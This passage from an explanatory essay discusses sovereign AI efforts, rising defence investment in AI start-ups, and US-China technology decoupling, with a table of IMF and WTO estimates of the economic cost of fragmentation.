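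- Vietnam relies on a domestic company, FPT, which announced a $200 million AI data centre with Nvidia in 2024. In her essay for the Bennett School of Public Policy, Diane Coyle describes how the country combines FPT and research on Vietnamese-language models with foreign partnerships.

None of these budgets comes close to the roughly $400 billion that four American companies invested in 2025, and India's five-year budget is about 0.3 per cent of that amount. Most of these projects also buy Nvidia's chips, so they give a government control over where its data is stored and who runs the machines, but not over the supply of chips. A country could still benefit considerably, especially if it mainly wants to use AI in hospitals and public offices rather than build the most capable model.

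Full self-sufficiency in AI would be wasteful for nearly all countries. Coyle recommends that governments identify their particular weak points, support openly available models and use public purchasing to strengthen domestic suppliers. These measures are a form of insurance and need not threaten other countries. The pursuit of sovereign AI begins to resemble an arms race when governments want it mainly for their armed forces.

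### Defence money and new competitors

In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, written for Chatham House, Bego (2026) expects current trends to produce a race with more competitors, closer ties to armed forces and less compatible technology. Defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Military contracts helped create Silicon Valley during the Cold War, and Bego thinks defence spending could now help smaller countries build their own AI industries.

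When AI companies work closely with their own country's armed forces, foreign governments may trust them less and want domestic suppliers instead. Those suppliers may also depend on military contracts, and so cause the same distrust elsewhere. Defence money could also keep the race going after private investors lose patience, because governments might rescue companies they consider vital to security.

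Bego divides the competition into three races: to build the most advanced models, to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. She expects smaller countries to do best in the last two, particularly if a fall in AI share prices shifts attention to cheaper models. Theoretical models such as the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which more competitors mean less safety, therefore apply only partly. A Korean company selling drone software does not push OpenAI to skip safety tests, but it does increase the number of armed forces with capable AI, and so the number of governments that would have to accept any limit on military uses.

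She presents her argument as speculative. She assumes fairly steady technical progress and leaves out AGI, which would make the race to the frontier matter far more than the other two. The venture capital she cites is also still small, at about 2 per cent of what the four large American companies invested that year.

### Partial and full separation

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in May 2025 that the United States wanted independence from China only in strategic goods such as medicines and semiconductors, not a general separation. The trade talks were consistent with that position. By November 2026 the two governments had set up a Board of Trade and a $30 billion framework for reducing tariffs, and had extended their truce to January 10, 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

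However, the list of strategic goods keeps growing. In October 2026, the US government told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and China objected (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). Ordinary trade between the two countries is shrinking too. American goods imports from China fell by about 30 per cent in 2025, mostly because of tariffs. China's trade surplus with the world still reached a record of about $1.2 trillion. Both countries therefore have less to lose from a break with each other.

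The difference between partial and full separation matters a great deal for the cost. International economists have estimated it with models of world trade:

| Estimate | What it assumes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Diego Cerdeiro and colleagues, IMF, 2021 | Trade in technology splits between rival centres | About 5% of GDP in many economies |
| Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers, WTO, 2022 | Two blocs almost stop trading, so poorer countries learn less from richer ones | Up to 12% of income in some regions |
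| Shekhar Aiyar and colleagues, IMF, 2023 | Anything from limited barriers and easy adjustment to a severe split and costly adjustment | 0.2% to 7% of world output |
| The same IMF paper | Technology splits as well as trade | 8% to 12% of output in some countries |
| WTO, 2025 | The world economy divides into two blocs | Nearly 7% of world output in the long run |

The IMF range of 0.2 to 7 per cent is about $230 billion to $8 trillion a year in a world economy of roughly $115 trillion. Present policy is much closer to the low end, because the United States and China still trade heavily with each other and most other countries trade with both. The losses in Góes and Bekkers's model are much smaller without the assumption that ideas spread through trade.

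None of these studies estimates the effects of a split in frontier AI. If AI speeds up growth, countries cut off from the best models could lose more than the estimates suggest, though they could lose less if they can download nearly equal models for free, as many now do from China. The estimates also leave out the cost of a war, which controls are meant to prevent but critics think they make more likely. A government that expects the leader in AI to dominate everyone else might accept even a 7 per cent loss, so the economic cost alone may not stop the split from widening.
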